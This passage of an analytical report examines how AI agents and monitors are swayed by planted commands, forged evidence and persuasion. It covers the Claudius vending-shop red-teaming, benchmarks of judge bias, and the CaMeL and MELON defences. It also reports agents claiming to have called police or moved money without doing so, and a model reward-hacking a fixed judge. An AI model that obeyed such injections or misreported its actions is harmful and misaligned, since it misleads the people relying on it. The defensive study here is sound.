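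Investigations reporter Katherine Long spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It responded by announcing a free-for-all meant to last one day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule he had made up and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

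The second version, which had Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, rejected requests for lower prices for a while. Long then showed Claudius a PDF describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also provided minutes of an invented board meeting that had purportedly suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the news after they discussed it, and everything became free again.

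The forged minutes contained an order, but they worked by giving the agents false evidence about who was in charge. A real board could have made the same decision, and the agents would have been right to follow it. Their mistake was to trust the documents without confirming them, and Stern mentions no attempt by either agent to check with Andon Labs.

This case easily meets much of the Carpenter and Moss standard for capture. The written instructions stated the principal's interest, prices moved against that interest, and the journalists intended the result. But Anthropic had invited the journalists to break the shop, so the trial shows what determined people could achieve, not how often ordinary customers would succeed. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its conversation record filled up. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards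 than the models it offers to the public.

### False credentials and fast offers in a simulated market

Researchers at Microsoft tested persuasion under more controlled conditions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where AI assistants bought meals or building work for customers from AI agents representing restaurants and contractors. Each assistant searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

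Each customer wanted specific items and amenities, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer, and any other purchase was worth nothing. For example, if a meal cost $20 on average, an assistant that bought a suitable one for $17 gained its customer $23 ($40 − $17). If the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the customer lost $17.

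The researchers then put different kinds of persuasion into one business's description. One version claimed false credentials, including a listing in the Michelin guide. Another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers as social proof, meaning evidence that other people approve. A third warned of food poisoning at competitors. Two more contained planted commands.

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly resisted the manipulation tactics. Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of them, while the stronger planted command had some effect on Gemini. Planted commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all their payments to the manipulative business. False credentials and social proof also increased the two small models' payments to it.

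The order of offers had a much larger effect. Assistants accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted false claims, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore influence it by replying first, without saying anything false.

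When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. One reason may be the assistants' habit of taking the first offer, which is harmless when the offers are equally good but leaves the customer worse off when a better one arrives later.

Competition can also encourage sellers to exaggerate without anyone asking them to. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents told only to compete wrote descriptions of software tools for AI buyers. With every model tested as a seller, the claims grew beyond what the tools could do. With one model, the descriptions became so inflated that buyers chose tools by their position in the list.

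### Whether newer AI judges are harder to sway

In a market, search and price affect an agent's choices as well as persuasion. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) isolated persuasion by adding a persuasive sentence to incorrect solutions to maths problems, without changing the mathematics. AI judges scored each solution from 0 to 5. When the sentence claimed that an expert had validated the answer, the average score GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on one set of problems rose from 4.20 to 4.45. All 14 judges were susceptible to some of the seven persuasion techniques. A claim that the judge had supported similar reasoning before caused the largest increases, up to 8%.

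Those judges all date from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question. The researchers then changed one feature, such as the order of the answers, and asked again. Because verdicts sometimes vary at random, they also repeated the original comparison unchanged and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. If swapping the answers changed 15 verdicts in 100 and repetition changed 4, the effect of order would be 11 in 100.

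By this measure, order had effects of 37 and 21 on the two older judges, but no more than 6 on any of the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padded answers, while all five newer judges marked them down, even when the padded answer was the better one. The newer judges reacted no less strongly to emotional language and citations.

Other tests of length bias disagree, so a principal should not assume that a judge prefers longer or shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some judges preferred padded answers while Claude preferred shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in 21 judges, but only on one benchmark.

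Cheaper monitors may not have improved as much. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The 2026 language models typically cost 37 times as much per judgement. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Five of the eight were biased towards an answer that most people supposedly preferred, while none of the newer language models was.

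The citations were invented, which makes the results hard to interpret. Adding one to the worse answer raised the typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The models seem to have treated a citation as a reason for distrust. This is a bias if they distrust real citations too, but sound judgement if they could tell that these were fake. Lukassen and colleagues say only a test with real citations could settle this. The effects of the emotional rewrites are also hard to interpret, because the rewriting may have made some answers less clear.

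### Resisting commands and resisting lies

Agents that can spend money face both planted commands and false stories. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against an AI attacker that posed as someone such as a relative or colleague and tried to get the user's agent to transfer money or reveal private information. In half the tests, the attacker also added commands telling the agent to ignore its safety rules. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on the 160 Chinese-language tasks.

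| Agent | False story alone | False story with planted commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with added safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |

Safety instructions almost eliminated GPT-5.4's losses to false stories, but it still failed in 45% of cases when the attacker added commands. Opus 4.6 did better with commands than without them, perhaps because an obvious command revealed the fraud.

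The models that did well in one test tended to do well in the other, with a correlation of about 0.83 between the two rankings across all 11 models. Some of that correlation is to be expected when both tests include a false story. Still, the suggestion by He and colleagues that the two kinds of resistance are independent seems too strong. It is safer to conclude that good results on one kind of attack don't guarantee good results on the other.

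Some of the apparent resistance also involved no real action. Agents claimed to have called the police or transferred money when they had used no tool to do so. Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims across the 160 tasks. Every model checked less than a third of the claims it could have verified.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.1 was good at ignoring distracting pop-ups and banners on shopping sites. But when a site changed the price before checkout, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to respond safely in about 90% of tests, even with a prompt meant to reduce the risk.

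### Why false evidence is harder to call a security failure

A monitor should never obey a command in the document it is reviewing. If deleting any such command changes the verdict, the monitor has failed.

The same test doesn't work for evidence. If a customer submits evidence that a parcel never arrived, deleting it should change the shop's decision. Whether the shop made a mistake depends on whether the evidence was genuine, whether its agent could have checked it and whether the check was worth doing. An agent that refunds $5 because of a convincing forgery may have followed a sensible policy and been unlucky. Even true evidence can mislead a perfectly rational monitor if the monitored party chose which tests to run.

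Arguments also help monitors recognise good answers, so ignoring them altogether is no solution. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge the same answers to questions about images, both with and without an explanation.

| Average across 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation | Deliberately persuasive explanation |
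|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

Cai and colleagues found that explanations made AI judges more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their average ability to tell right from wrong. Ordinary explanations misled the judges as much as ones written to persuade, so filtering out manipulative language would achieve little. But removing the explanations would almost double the share of right answers that the judges rejected. Two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions because they rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, though explanations misled Luna on a separate set of questions.

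Agents that handle money also face a trade-off between resisting deception and accepting legitimate requests. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) gave attackers forged documents, images and websites. These raised the success rate of attacks from 19.9% to 29.2%, even though agents checked more of the attackers' claims. Claude Opus 5 was the hardest of seven models to deceive and fell for 7.1% of attacks in the main test, but it also refused 32.1% of legitimate requests.

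Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests, 20 of them fraudulent. At those rates, an agent would pay one or two of the fraudsters and refuse about 315 of the 980 honest customers. A shop might accept wrongly refusing that many customers when the transfers are large, but not when the refunds are small, such as for a missing bag of crisps.

Stricter instructions can reduce losses by making an agent more cautious about acting, without making it better at recognising forgeries. When He and colleagues added five safety rules to GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate of attacks on the Chinese tasks fell from 34.8% to 10.8%, but the share of forged material that the model failed to identify rose from 50.4% to 63.5%.

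A security failure can be defined by what the agent had permission to do, without settling what it should have believed. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) points out that an agent can write an accurate report and still request an action that its user never authorised. By this definition, Claudius failed if it had no authority to stop charging, however genuine the board minutes looked. The definition is less useful for an AI monitor that grades papers or adverts, because the monitor always has the authority to give a favourable verdict, even when the evidence behind it is false.

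### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up money, information or access, for example by pretending to be their boss. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real attacks now look less like crude commands and more like a con artist's messages.

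OpenAI gives the example of an email about a company restructuring that tells the reader's AI assistant it has full authorisation to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in 50% of tests on ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss such attacks because recognising them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

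OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker, so it limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious messages. Developers should similarly assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage those attacks can do. For instance, if ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check can block the transfer or ask the user to confirm it.

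The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called OpenAI's earlier comparison of prompt injection to social engineering misleading. It argued that prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, the inability of language models to reliably separate instructions from data, rather than human weaknesses such as inattention and trust. The comparison might also make a flaw that OpenAI should fix look like an unavoidable part of life online.

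The objection is strongest for hidden commands, such as white text on a white page, which a customer service worker could not be tricked into obeying. It is weaker for attacks that rely on a believable story, as Long's board minutes did. Models also respond to some of the persuasion techniques that work on people. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an experiment with 126,000 conversations in which classic principles of persuasion raised three leading models' compliance with requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. The technical flaw has a human parallel too. Ye and colleagues found that models mistake text for a user's request when it sounds like one, much as an employee might trust a caller who sounds like the boss.

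A successful deception is also easier to repeat on AI agents than on human workers. A con artist who fools one worker has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. Thousands of companies may use the same AI model, so an attacker can practise on one copy and then use the successful message on the others. Adding a second agent also helps less if both run on the same model, as Claudius and Cash did.

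OpenAI's remedy works best when an agent's mistakes cost money. An employer that caps refunds at $50 knows the most it can lose on each one. But neither a spending limit nor a check on outgoing data would stop a model from recommending a flawed paper or overlooking a false claim in a court filing, because the model spends nothing and sends nothing to a third party. The harm comes from the model's verdict, so limiting that harm means limiting how much the principal relies on the verdict.

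## Agent designs that separate reading from acting

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI monitor to check the safety report that a supplier sends with each batch of valves. If the report shows that the valves hold the required pressure of 40 bar, the monitor can pay the supplier's $50,000 invoice. Because the same system reads the supplier's text and controls the manufacturer's money, a command hidden in the report could lead directly to a payment.

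Developers can try to make the model ignore commands in the text it reads. They can also accept that it will sometimes obey one, and build the system so that obeying does little damage.

### Ranking instructions and marking text

One way to make a model ignore planted commands is to train it to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and anything in a document or on a web page comes last. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *MELON* that retraining a model to resist injection is expensive and may make it worse at ordinary tasks. The ranking also fails if the model mistakes part of the report for the user's request, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

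An easier defence is to put markers around the supplier's report to show the model where the untrusted text begins and ends. Zhu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. Without a defence, four kinds of planted command succeeded against GPT-4o in 16.1% of cases on average. Marking the untrusted text lowered this to 13.4%. With o3-mini, marking did not change the success rate of the most successful kind of command.

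### Two models and a controller

In April 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes a privileged model that takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. It could handle the valve report as follows:

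1. The manufacturer asks the system to check the report and pay the invoice if the valves are safe.
2. The privileged model asks for the report. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $REPORT and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $REPORT and a verdict. The controller sends the full text to the quarantined model.
4. The quarantined model returns a summary and either "safe" or "unsafe". The controller stores the summary as $SUMMARY, and the privileged model never sees it.
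5. The controller checks that the verdict is one of the two permitted words and passes it on.
6. If the word is "safe", the privileged model orders the payment. The controller shows $SUMMARY to the manufacturer.

A hidden instruction for the monitor to email the manufacturer's customer list would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. Willison assumes in his design that this model could "go rogue at any moment".

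Step 5 is an exception to the rule that the quarantined model's output must never reach the privileged model. Willison allows the output through when software can confirm that it is one of a fixed set of categories, because a single permitted word cannot contain a new command, though it can still be wrong.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The summary can also mislead the person who reads it.

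### How CaMeL uses plans, labels and rules

Willison's pattern also has a flaw he did not notice. Suppose the manufacturer wants the money to go to the bank account printed in the report. The privileged model has to get the account number from the quarantined model, and a fraudster who tampered with the report could have hidden an instruction to return a different one. The system would then follow its plan exactly and pay the fraudster.

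*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, points out this flaw using the example of a document sent to the wrong email address. It proposes a solution called CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning). Willison explains how the system works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Before any model reads the report, the privileged model turns the manufacturer's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program might fetch the report, get the account number and a verdict from the quarantined model, and make the payment if the verdict is "safe". Because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads the report, nothing in the report can add a step to it.

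The quarantined model must return each answer in a format that the program specifies, such as an account number. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to each value, which are the "capabilities" in the system's name. The labels record where a value came from and who may read it, and they carry over to anything derived from it. Because the report is untrusted, the account number taken from it is untrusted too.

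The interpreter then checks each action against a set of rules. It might always allow the program to fetch a report, but allow a payment only to an account on the manufacturer's approved list. For any other account, a person would decide whether to allow the payment.

The hidden line can still change the account number that the quarantined model returns, but it cannot change the label or the rule. Neither depends on a model recognising the attack, which is why Willison prefers CaMeL to filters that use more AI. Even if a filter catches 99% of planted commands, attackers will look for the rest.

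Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo but does not fully solve prompt injection. Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the manufacturer's list of accounts is out of date, the system will keep asking a clerk to approve honest payments, and the clerk may start approving every request. Willison worries about this because even experienced security experts find such rules hard to write.

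Fixing the plan in advance can also make the monitor less useful. Suppose page 12 of the report mentions that the supplier retested three valves. A good inspector would ask why, but the program would do so only if the privileged model had included that question in the plan before anyone opened the report. The board's inspectors in Gujarat found more of the worst polluters when they could choose where to look, and a fixed plan loses some of that advantage.

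The loss should be smaller for narrow tasks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies several restrictive designs to ten kinds of agent, from simple computer assistants to software engineering agents, seeking meaningful security without restricting the agents too much. Paying invoices is more predictable than most of a general assistant's work, so it probably suits a fixed plan. Courts can divide the work in a similar way, and Brazil's National Justice Council recommends that a separate system prepare each petition before an AI tool reads it.

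### A simpler gate on actions

A single rule can provide some of the same protection. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a home system in which an agent that has read a web page cannot write files, send messages or run commands for the rest of that task. A small program outside the model checks every action and cancels the forbidden ones.

In September 2026, Saxton tested the system with a fake council web page about bin collections. The page gave the price of a subscription as £52 and contained six planted instructions. The text-extraction software discarded two of them, and the other four reached the model. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, and each time the model gave the correct answer, listed the four instructions as untrusted and did not follow them.

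The gate never had to block anything, but Saxton still relies on it rather than on the model's good behaviour, because the next page will use different wording. Three correct answers to one page are also weak evidence of how often the model would fail.

The same gate would be too strict for the valve monitor because it would prevent the monitor from ever making a payment after reading a report. The manufacturer would have to have another component make payments, and that component would need the monitor's verdict.

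### Rerunning the agent without its task

MELON, the defence that Zhu and colleagues propose, keeps reading and acting in a single agent and looks for signs that planted text has redirected it. An agent's actions should normally depend on the user's request, but a redirected agent will probably do the same thing whatever the user asked.

MELON therefore runs the agent twice. In the valve example, one run has the manufacturer's real request. The other has the same report but a neutral task, such as summarising the text and carrying out any instructions in it. MELON compares the tools that the agent tries to use in each run before the real run can act:

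- If the report is honest, the real run tries to pay the invoice because the manufacturer asked it to. The neutral run only writes a summary. The actions differ, so the payment goes through.
- If the report contains a command to pay the supplier, both runs may try to make the payment. The actions match, so MELON stops the agent.

The two runs may not reach the planted command at the same time, since the real run might finish the user's task first. MELON therefore stores every action from the neutral run and compares each new action in the real run with all of them. It uses a similarity score, not an exact match, so two emails to the same attacker count as the same action even if their subject lines differ.

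Zhu and colleagues compared MELON with other defences on 629 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. The results below are for GPT-4o, averaged over the four kinds of planted command.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 80.4% | 69.1% |
| Marking untrusted text | 13.4% | 82.5% | 69.8% |
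| Repeating the user's request | 9.2% | 83.5% | 77.9% |
| Allowing only tools chosen in advance | 2.3% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| AI detector that reads the text first | 1.3% | 81.4% | 20.8% |
| MELON | 0.2% | 68.0% | 58.8% |
| MELON with the request repeated | 0.3% | 76.3% | 68.7% |

MELON almost eliminated successful attacks, but it roughly doubled the cost of running the model and lowered GPT-4o's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 12 percentage points. Repeating the user's request recovered most of that loss. All nine of MELON's false alarms occurred when users had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside document, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider those requests risky in themselves.

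Choosing the tools in advance would not help the manufacturer much. The monitor needs the payment tool to do its job, and that is the tool a dishonest supplier would want it to use.

The AI detector scores poorly in the last column because it stops the whole task when it finds a planted command, even one the agent would have ignored. That is a serious drawback for an assistant that has to finish its work, but less so for a monitor, because the manufacturer would probably want a person to look at any report that contained a hidden command.

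Zhu and colleagues also propose using many neutral runs, each with a different task, and averaging their similarity scores. If the runs make independent errors, the chance of a wrong decision is at most

exp(−2nd²),

where n is the number of runs and d is the distance between the average score and the threshold for an alarm. With 100 runs and a distance of 0.2, that is about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018%, which does not match its own formula.) But the errors are unlikely to be independent when the same model reads the same report 100 times. A command that only works alongside the manufacturer's request, for example, might fail in every neutral run and so escape detection in all of them.

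### Success rates in 2026

The MELON results come from models that are now old. More recent figures vary widely with the task, the attacker and the number of attempts.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark, run by the security company Gray Swan, that uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions across 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, and at least once in 1.0% of cases with 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most of the others.

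Even a low success rate can matter to a manufacturer that receives reports regularly. If each planted command has an independent 1% chance of success, a supplier that tries a new one every month has an 11% chance of succeeding at least once in a year (1 − 0.99¹²). But each failed attempt also gives somebody another chance to find the hidden text.

The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones. In adaptive testing, attackers revise their attempts in response to the defence, and they have broken many published defences this way. Anthropic therefore also reports tests against stronger attackers. The percentages in this table are shares of all attempts, so they are not directly comparable with the benchmark's results.

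| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40 scenarios) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Controlling a computer screen, adaptive attacker | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

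Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it used for the test. Anthropic considers this much easier for the attacker than real conditions, where a supplier would not know exactly how the manufacturer had set up its monitor. But with the safeguards on, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

The 56.87% figure also mostly measures a different model, the older Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter detects content that might help with hacking. That happened to about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A principal who tests one model may therefore be relying on another for some verdicts.

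Results for one kind of task do not carry over to another. VentureBeat, citing an earlier system card from February 2026, reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model controlled a computer screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

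These tests provide little evidence about whether planted commands can change a monitor's verdict. The scenarios in the Gray Swan benchmark involve harmful actions such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments, so a command that only got a monitor to write "safe" would not count as a successful attack. The peer-review experiments are better evidence of that risk, because planted commands raised the scores that some models gave to most papers.

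### Why a false report still gets through

Suppose the supplier's valves failed at 25 bar, but the supplier reports that they held at 45 bar. Every defence works as designed, but the manufacturer still pays for unsafe valves. Training the monitor to rank instructions does not help, because the false statement is not an instruction. Markers correctly identify it as the supplier's text. In CaMeL, the program stays the same, the quarantined model copies the figure accurately, the label shows the right source, and the money goes to an approved account. In MELON, nothing in the neutral run prompts a payment, so there is no matching action.

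A stricter rule would not solve this. The monitor bases its verdict on an untrusted report, so the verdict is untrusted too. If the manufacturer forbids any payment that depends on an untrusted verdict, the monitor can never approve an invoice, and a person has to decide every case. If the manufacturer allows such payments, the supplier can influence them through the verdict. An assistant can often do its job without letting outside text decide what happens next, but a monitor can't, because its decision has to depend on the report.

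Separation still prevents the supplier from using the report to change the payment amount, send the money elsewhere or obtain the manufacturer's files. At most, the supplier can change the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". This would be a large reduction in risk for an office assistant, but a wrong verdict could cost the manufacturer much more than the $50,000 invoice if the valves fail in use.

Planted commands can exploit the same gap. If a hidden line told the quarantined model to rate the valves safe and it obeyed, its answer would be a permitted word, and the controller would pass it on. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed and found that 48 worked through the text of the agent's answer instead of a tool, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. Comparing the answers as well would not easily fix this, because two runs that obeyed the same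 command can word their answers differently. In one test, comparing answers and tools together raised the success rate of attacks from 0.95% to 17.33%.

Saxton's fake council page contained a command of this kind. One of the instructions that reached the model was to tell him that the £52 subscription was free. The model ignored it, but his gate could not have stopped a false answer, because the model can give one without using a tool.

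Images can sway a model without containing a command. *We Need a Same-Origin Policy for AI Agents*, a blog post by a researcher who helped develop an attack called TRAP, describes how small changes to a picture can make a model associate it with a quality such as luxury, though it looks almost the same to a person. TRAP succeeded against GPT-4o in 63% of tests. The post argues that agents need strict boundaries like those in web browsers, which limit what a script can reach without judging whether it is malicious. Such boundaries would limit the damage from many attacks, but not from TRAP when the agent's job is to choose the best picture.

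The manufacturer can make the verdict harder to influence by asking the quarantined model a narrower question. The model could copy the test pressure and the page number instead of judging whether the valves are safe, and ordinary software could compare the pressure with the 40-bar requirement. Praise for the supplier's safety culture would have no effect. A hidden command could still change the figure, but a clerk could check it against the page in seconds. This works less well for a scientific paper or a legal argument, which no single number can settle, and it does not help if the number on the page is false.

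The manufacturer should also choose the reading model carefully. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the privileged one, because extracting data is usually easier than writing a plan. That makes sense for finding an email address, but in the valve example the plan is only a few steps long, and judging the report is the hard part. Lukassen and colleagues found that some cheap AI judges were much easier to sway than leading language models, so a cheaper reader could give a worse verdict.

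The manufacturer could use CaMeL's labels to help guard against false statements by requiring evidence from another source. For example, a rule could block payment unless the test pressure came from a laboratory's own records as well as from the supplier's report. The interpreter could enforce that rule without trusting either model, but it could not tell whether the laboratory had tested the valves or copied the supplier's figures.

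## Which institutional safeguards carry over to AI monitors

Designs such as CaMeL can stop a supplier's report from redirecting a payment, but they can't help the manufacturer decide whether to believe the report. Regulators, courts and auditors have worked on that problem for much longer than software developers have. But they designed their safeguards for human monitors, and AI monitors fail for partly different reasons.

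### How AI monitors differ from human ones

An AI monitor has no career to protect and no use for a bribe, and it can read far more than a human inspector has time for. The principal can also rerun it on altered evidence. For example, the manufacturer could delete one paragraph from the valve report and see whether the verdict changes.

One rerun is not enough, because a model's answer can change for no good reason. Gabison and Xian (2025) list this instability among the ways AI agents differ from the agents of economic theory in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. The manufacturer should run each version several times. If the monitor approves the original report nine times out of ten and the shortened one only twice, the deleted paragraph probably mattered.

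The main disadvantage is that every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A supplier can therefore privately test drafts on the same public model until one gets a good verdict.

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to solve maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model acting as judge accepted its answer. The judge never changed. After a while, it was accepting more answers while fewer of them were correct, because the trained model had learned to convince the judge instead of solving the problems. A supplier that rehearses by redrafting its reports has a much weaker tool than training, but it too is working against a monitor that doesn't change.

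AI monitors don't respond to rewards and threats as employees do. The risk of losing a licence may make a human inspector more careful, but a model has no licence. Safeguards therefore lose any effect that depends on rewarding or threatening the monitor, but they can still work by bringing in outside evidence or deterring the monitored party.

### Is a planted command forgery?

Hidden commands arguably have little to do with capture. If an applicant forges a letter from a minister and a clerk issues a permit because of it, the applicant has deceived the clerk, not captured her. A hidden command in a valve report similarly leads the model to mistake the supplier's words for the manufacturer's. A ministry deals with forgery by checking where letters come from and punishing forgers, whereas it deals with capture by changing whom its officials depend on for money and information.

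Economic theory gives this objection some support. The models of collusion and disclosure, and the model of opposing advocates described below, all assume that nobody can fabricate evidence. The principal can rely on their safeguards only after getting some protection against forgery, such as labels that record where each passage came from.

But the objection covers only one of the four ways to influence a monitor's verdict. A supplier that selects its evidence, writes most of the record or chooses its own monitor hasn't forged anything. Forged orders can also lead to capture if they keep working. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from organisation theory, for the instructions an agent carries out without questioning them. If a permit clerk accepts any letter on the right notepaper, and the ministry leaves her in the job, applicants effectively control the permits.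 A model that obeys the same hidden line in every report is in the same position, so it makes sense to call it captured, even if a single planted command is better described as forgery.

### Choosing the monitor and checking its work

In Gujarat, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% after plants lost the power to choose and pay their auditors, and engineers began repeating some of the auditors' readings. Independent selection is easy to copy for AI monitors. The manufacturer, not the supplier, should select the model, write its instructions and pay for each review. The manufacturer should also make sure that the company that makes the monitoring software doesn't earn money from the suppliers being evaluated.

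The law might give companies a reason to choose their AI monitors carefully. In the United States, a business can be liable if it hires someone without reasonable care or fails to supervise them, and a third party suffers harm. Gabison and Xian suggest that both kinds of liability could apply to companies that delegate to AI agents. If a faulty valve injured someone, a court could then ask how the manufacturer had chosen its monitor.

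Back-checks need more adaptation. Gujarat's auditors probably became more accurate partly because they feared losing work. A model won't become more careful because someone might repeat its review, so the manufacturer has to act on the results by replacing the monitor or changing its instructions. But back-checks still measure accuracy well. If 5% of the reports the monitor approves are bad, a random sample of 60 approved reports has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad report (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

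The back-check must use new evidence. If the supplier reports a pressure of 45 bar for valves that failed at 25, rerunning the model on the same report will repeat the mistake, but an engineer who tests a valve from the batch will find it. The manufacturer uses the monitor because testing every batch instead of relying on the report would be too expensive.

### Missing evidence and records of contact

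Milgrom's sceptical inspector assumes the worst about anything a factory leaves out of its report. This rule may be easier to apply with software than with people. A simple program can count the readings in a report and treat each missing one as a failure before any language model reads the text. It does this for every report, and a friendly covering letter doesn't affect the result.

The principal must know what the report should contain and be able to verify what the supplier sends. It also needs a fair rule for suppliers that never had a particular test, because otherwise it will treat them as if they were hiding bad results. A list of required items can go out of date. The American regulators who set training requirements for the 737 MAX had a description of its software that looked complete, but they also needed Boeing to report later changes. A disclosure rule should therefore require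 updates as well as documents.

Records of contact help outsiders see who has influenced a decision. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency's logs showed how rarely public-interest groups contacted it before it published a rule. An AI monitor's record should include every file and instruction it received, its model version and each verdict. If the record also shows the source of each passage, a reader can tell when the monitor has copied a supplier's judgement. Copying of this kind was hard to see in the German glyphosate assessment.

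A record helps only if somebody independent reads it. Publishing all of it could help suppliers prepare by studying which arguments the monitor accepted. The manufacturer could instead show the full record to an auditor and give each supplier only the reasons for the verdict on its own case. Those reasons would still teach the supplier something, but without them it could not challenge a mistake.

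### Why one investigator may not argue both sides

Courts usually don't ask one official to argue for both the prosecution and the defence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gave an economic explanation for this, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes and extends.

In the model, a decision maker can choose A, choose B or leave things as they are. She chooses A if she has evidence only for A, and B if she has evidence only for B. If she has evidence for both or neither, she changes nothing. She hires people to search for evidence, but she can make their pay depend only on her decision, not on how hard they searched or what they found.

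Suppose an agency may tighten a factory's emissions limit, loosen it or leave it alone. Investigating either side costs $1,000 and turns up evidence 40% of the time. If one investigator has to decide at the start whether to research one side or both, her chances of changing the limit are:

- 40% if she researches one side;
- 48% if she researches both (2 × 0.4 × 0.6).

The second search raises the chance of a change in the limit by only eight percentage points, to 48%, because evidence on one side often cancels out evidence on the other. An agency that pays her for a change must therefore offer $12,500 to make the second search worth $1,000 to her. Her average pay is then $6,000 (48% of $12,500) for $2,000 of work. If a search found evidence at least half the time, no reward of this kind would persuade her to research both sides. Paying her when the limit stays the same would not help, since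 she could earn that money by doing nothing.

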